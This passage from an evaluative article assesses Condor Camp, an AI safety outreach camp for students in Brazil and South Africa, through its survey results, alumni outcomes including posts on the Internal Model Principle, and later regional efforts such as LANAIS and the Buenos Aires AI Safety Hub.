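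Condor preferred newcomers, so it may have rejected some applicants because they already knew the field. Those people would be more likely to enter it anyway, and including them in the comparison would make the camp look less effective than it was. With 20 people in each group, the difference between 32% and 20% is also only about two people, which could easily be chance, so Condor would have had to combine data from several camps. It has not published any such comparison.

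### The South African results

The results from South Africa are easier to interpret because the number of participants is known. Medina reported that eight of the 24 students (33%) had applied to entry-level programmes, including a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. All eight passed the initial screening and two reached later stages. She did not say whether either got a place.

Six students started AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and two at Stellenbosch University. According to Medina, these were the first such groups at universities. Two participants worked through AI Safety Cape Town on evaluations for the UK government's AI institute, which tests advanced models.

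These actions are better evidence than opinions about the camp. They also fit Condor's plan, since a third of the students had applied for something by the time Medina reported. The results don't show how many would have applied anyway, and there is no public information on whether the two university groups lasted.

Condor also asked the students before and after the camp what stood in their way.

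| Perceived barrier | Before the camp | After the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 people | 8 people |
| Lack of contacts | 11 people | 9 people |
| Uncertainty about career paths | 11 people | 8 people |
| Funding | 5 people | 10 people |

The number worried about their knowledge fell by nearly half. (Condor called this a 28% decrease, but meant 28 percentage points.) This shows that students felt better prepared, but not that they had learned enough to do the work. The small drop in worry about contacts is more surprising, because meeting people in the field was one of the main reasons to hold a camp in person.

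Worry about funding doubled. One explanation is that students who had only been curious about AI safety began to consider it seriously and noticed how few people would pay them to do it. In that case, the increase is partly a sign of success. It is still a problem for the programme, because a convinced student who cannot afford an unpaid year of study may have to take another job.

The survey also recorded a 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety. If this figure was calculated like the others, about three more people had such goals. Condor's percentages for the barriers imply 25 respondents, one more than the number of participants, so either there is a small error or a non-participant filled in the form.

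Only 18 of the 24 participants seem to have rated the camp. Condor reports that seven people, or 38.89%, scored it 3 out of 5 in comparison with similar experiences for talented students, and seven is 38.89% of 18. The average score of 4.06 also fits 18 answers. The 83.33% who would recommend the camp to friends are probably 15 of the same 18, though 20 out of 24 would give the same percentage. If it was 15, between 63% and 88% of all participants would recommend the camp, depending on what the other six thought.

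Students gave the camp 4.71 out of 5 overall. Their comparison of it with other programmes is more useful, because people tend to rate any enjoyable week highly. On that comparison, more than a third of those who answered gave the camp only the middle score.

### Alumni in research

José Pedro Faustino, the alumnus whose later work is easiest to follow, taught CondorXL after his first camp. He had already done undergraduate research on differential equations, and has said that he always preferred theory. He later joined Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair that works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave.

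Two posts from this period, *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* and *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, are almost certainly his. In the first, the author thanks three members of Dovetail. He wrote it during a fellowship with Altair, paid for by the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, another Dovetail fellow recommends "Jose's posts" to readers who want more of the mathematics.

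The posts explain a theorem by Cai and Wonham from control theory, the study of systems, such as thermostats, that regulate something else. Roughly, the theorem is that a controller that regulates perfectly, without reacting to each new outside change, must contain a model of its environment. This interests AI safety researchers because it might help them predict what is inside a capable system from how well it performs.

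In the simplified version, x is the state of the outside system, α(x) is its state one step later, and γ(x) is what the controller registers. The first assumption is that if the controller registers two states as the same now, it will also register them as the same one step later. In symbols, if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)). What the controller registers now therefore determines what it will register next, so it can update itself without observing the outside system again.

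This can be a very poor model. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of a robot that walks along the whole numbers one step at a time, with a controller that registers only whether the robot's position is odd or even. The controller can stay correct forever by alternating between the two, but it does not represent the robot's steady movement to the right.

The second assumption rules this out because it requires any two different starting states to produce different observations at some point. Under the first assumption, two states that look the same at the start will look the same forever. So different states must look different from the start, and the controller's model must match the outside system exactly.

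The second post covers the general theorem, in which the controller needs to run on its own only after the system has settled down. The author acknowledges that the theorem applies only to systems with no randomness, that interesting examples are hard to find, and that the controller is not really an agent because it doesn't act on the world. The posts explain an existing result rather than prove a major new one, but they are careful technical work, and at least one other researcher found them useful.

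Condor can reasonably claim to have introduced Faustino to the field. Its contribution to his later progress is less clear, because he was already a strong mathematician and also needed a study grant, a fellowship and a research group that would take him.

Condor Camp also reported that two students at FGV in Rio de Janeiro had written a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the exact computations inside an AI model, and had started a class on the subject. It did not name the students or say how many people took the class. If the class continued, it may matter more than the handbook, because so few people in Brazil could teach AI safety.

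These cases show that a camp could lead to serious work, but not how often it did. Alumni who publish or join a board are easy to find, but the record doesn't include those who went into banking or lost interest.

### What outlasted the camp

Condor has since wound down, but two of its alumni, João Lucas Duim and Juan Belieni, are on the board of LANAIS, the Latin American Network for AI Safety. Duim attended an early camp and returned as a mentor in Mexico City, and FGV named Belieni among its seven students at the third camp. Four of the board's nine members are from Brazil.

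LANAIS launched with an online event on 28 June 2025. Its founders thought that AI safety efforts in the region were too isolated and underfunded. They planned a directory of people and organisations, career guides for Latin Americans, occasional events and help for new local groups. The network did not describe itself as a successor to Condor. It connects people who are already interested in AI safety, whereas Condor paid for students to spend a week finding out whether they were interested.

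The closest thing to a replacement for Condor's training is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) in Argentina, which was founded in 2024 and works all year in one city. BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a 13-week introductory course, a weekly workshop where participants reproduce recent research in code, and a club that discusses papers every two weeks. Advanced students can apply to a sister project, AISAR, for a six-month research scholarship that takes 20 hours a week and pays $600 a month, plus money for computing. BAISH co-founder Eitan Sprejer is on the LANAIS board with Duim and Belieni.

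The AISAR scholarship addresses the worry that doubled in South Africa. It pays $3,600 over six months, about $1,000 more than Condor spent on each South African participant for a week. The stipend understates what AISAR spends per student, because it leaves out mentors, staff and computing. Even so, a student can produce something to show an employer in six months of part-time research, but not in a week at a camp.

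In its funding appeal *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH reported that its WhatsApp group had more than 250 people and that the hub had been instrumental in placing at least five members in full-time AI safety roles. Condor could point to only one or two positions, but BAISH's five include its own directors, and BAISH has no comparison group either. Coefficient Giving, Condor's main funder, supported the AISAR scholarships, which first went to six people in the second half of 2025 and were to go to 15 in the next round.

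A hub mainly helps people who live nearby, while Condor could bring together students from all over Brazil, including some whose universities had no AI safety group. The two models would probably work best together, with a camp to find people and local groups to keep them involved. Condor tried this in South Africa but had few such groups to work with in Brazil.

Starting such groups is hard even when many people are interested. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a weekend research competition in Colombia in 2026 that drew 179 applications and cost about $104 per attendee. The organiser, a volunteer with a full-time job, wanted to build something like the Buenos Aires hub, and found that the main obstacle was organisers' time rather than talent or money. People wanted to continue after the event, but nobody had time to organise further activities.

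The same competition had sites in São Paulo, Florianópolis, Cape Town and Johannesburg, which together produced 31 of the 216 entries. It is not known whether any Condor alumni took part, but students in both countries where Condor recruited now have other ways to try AI safety research. South Africa also has a longer programme, a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town run by AI Safety South Africa. Ten people from eight countries finished it in April 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellowship accepted only about one applicant in a hundred, so most students who leave a camp wanting to do research would need something less selective first.
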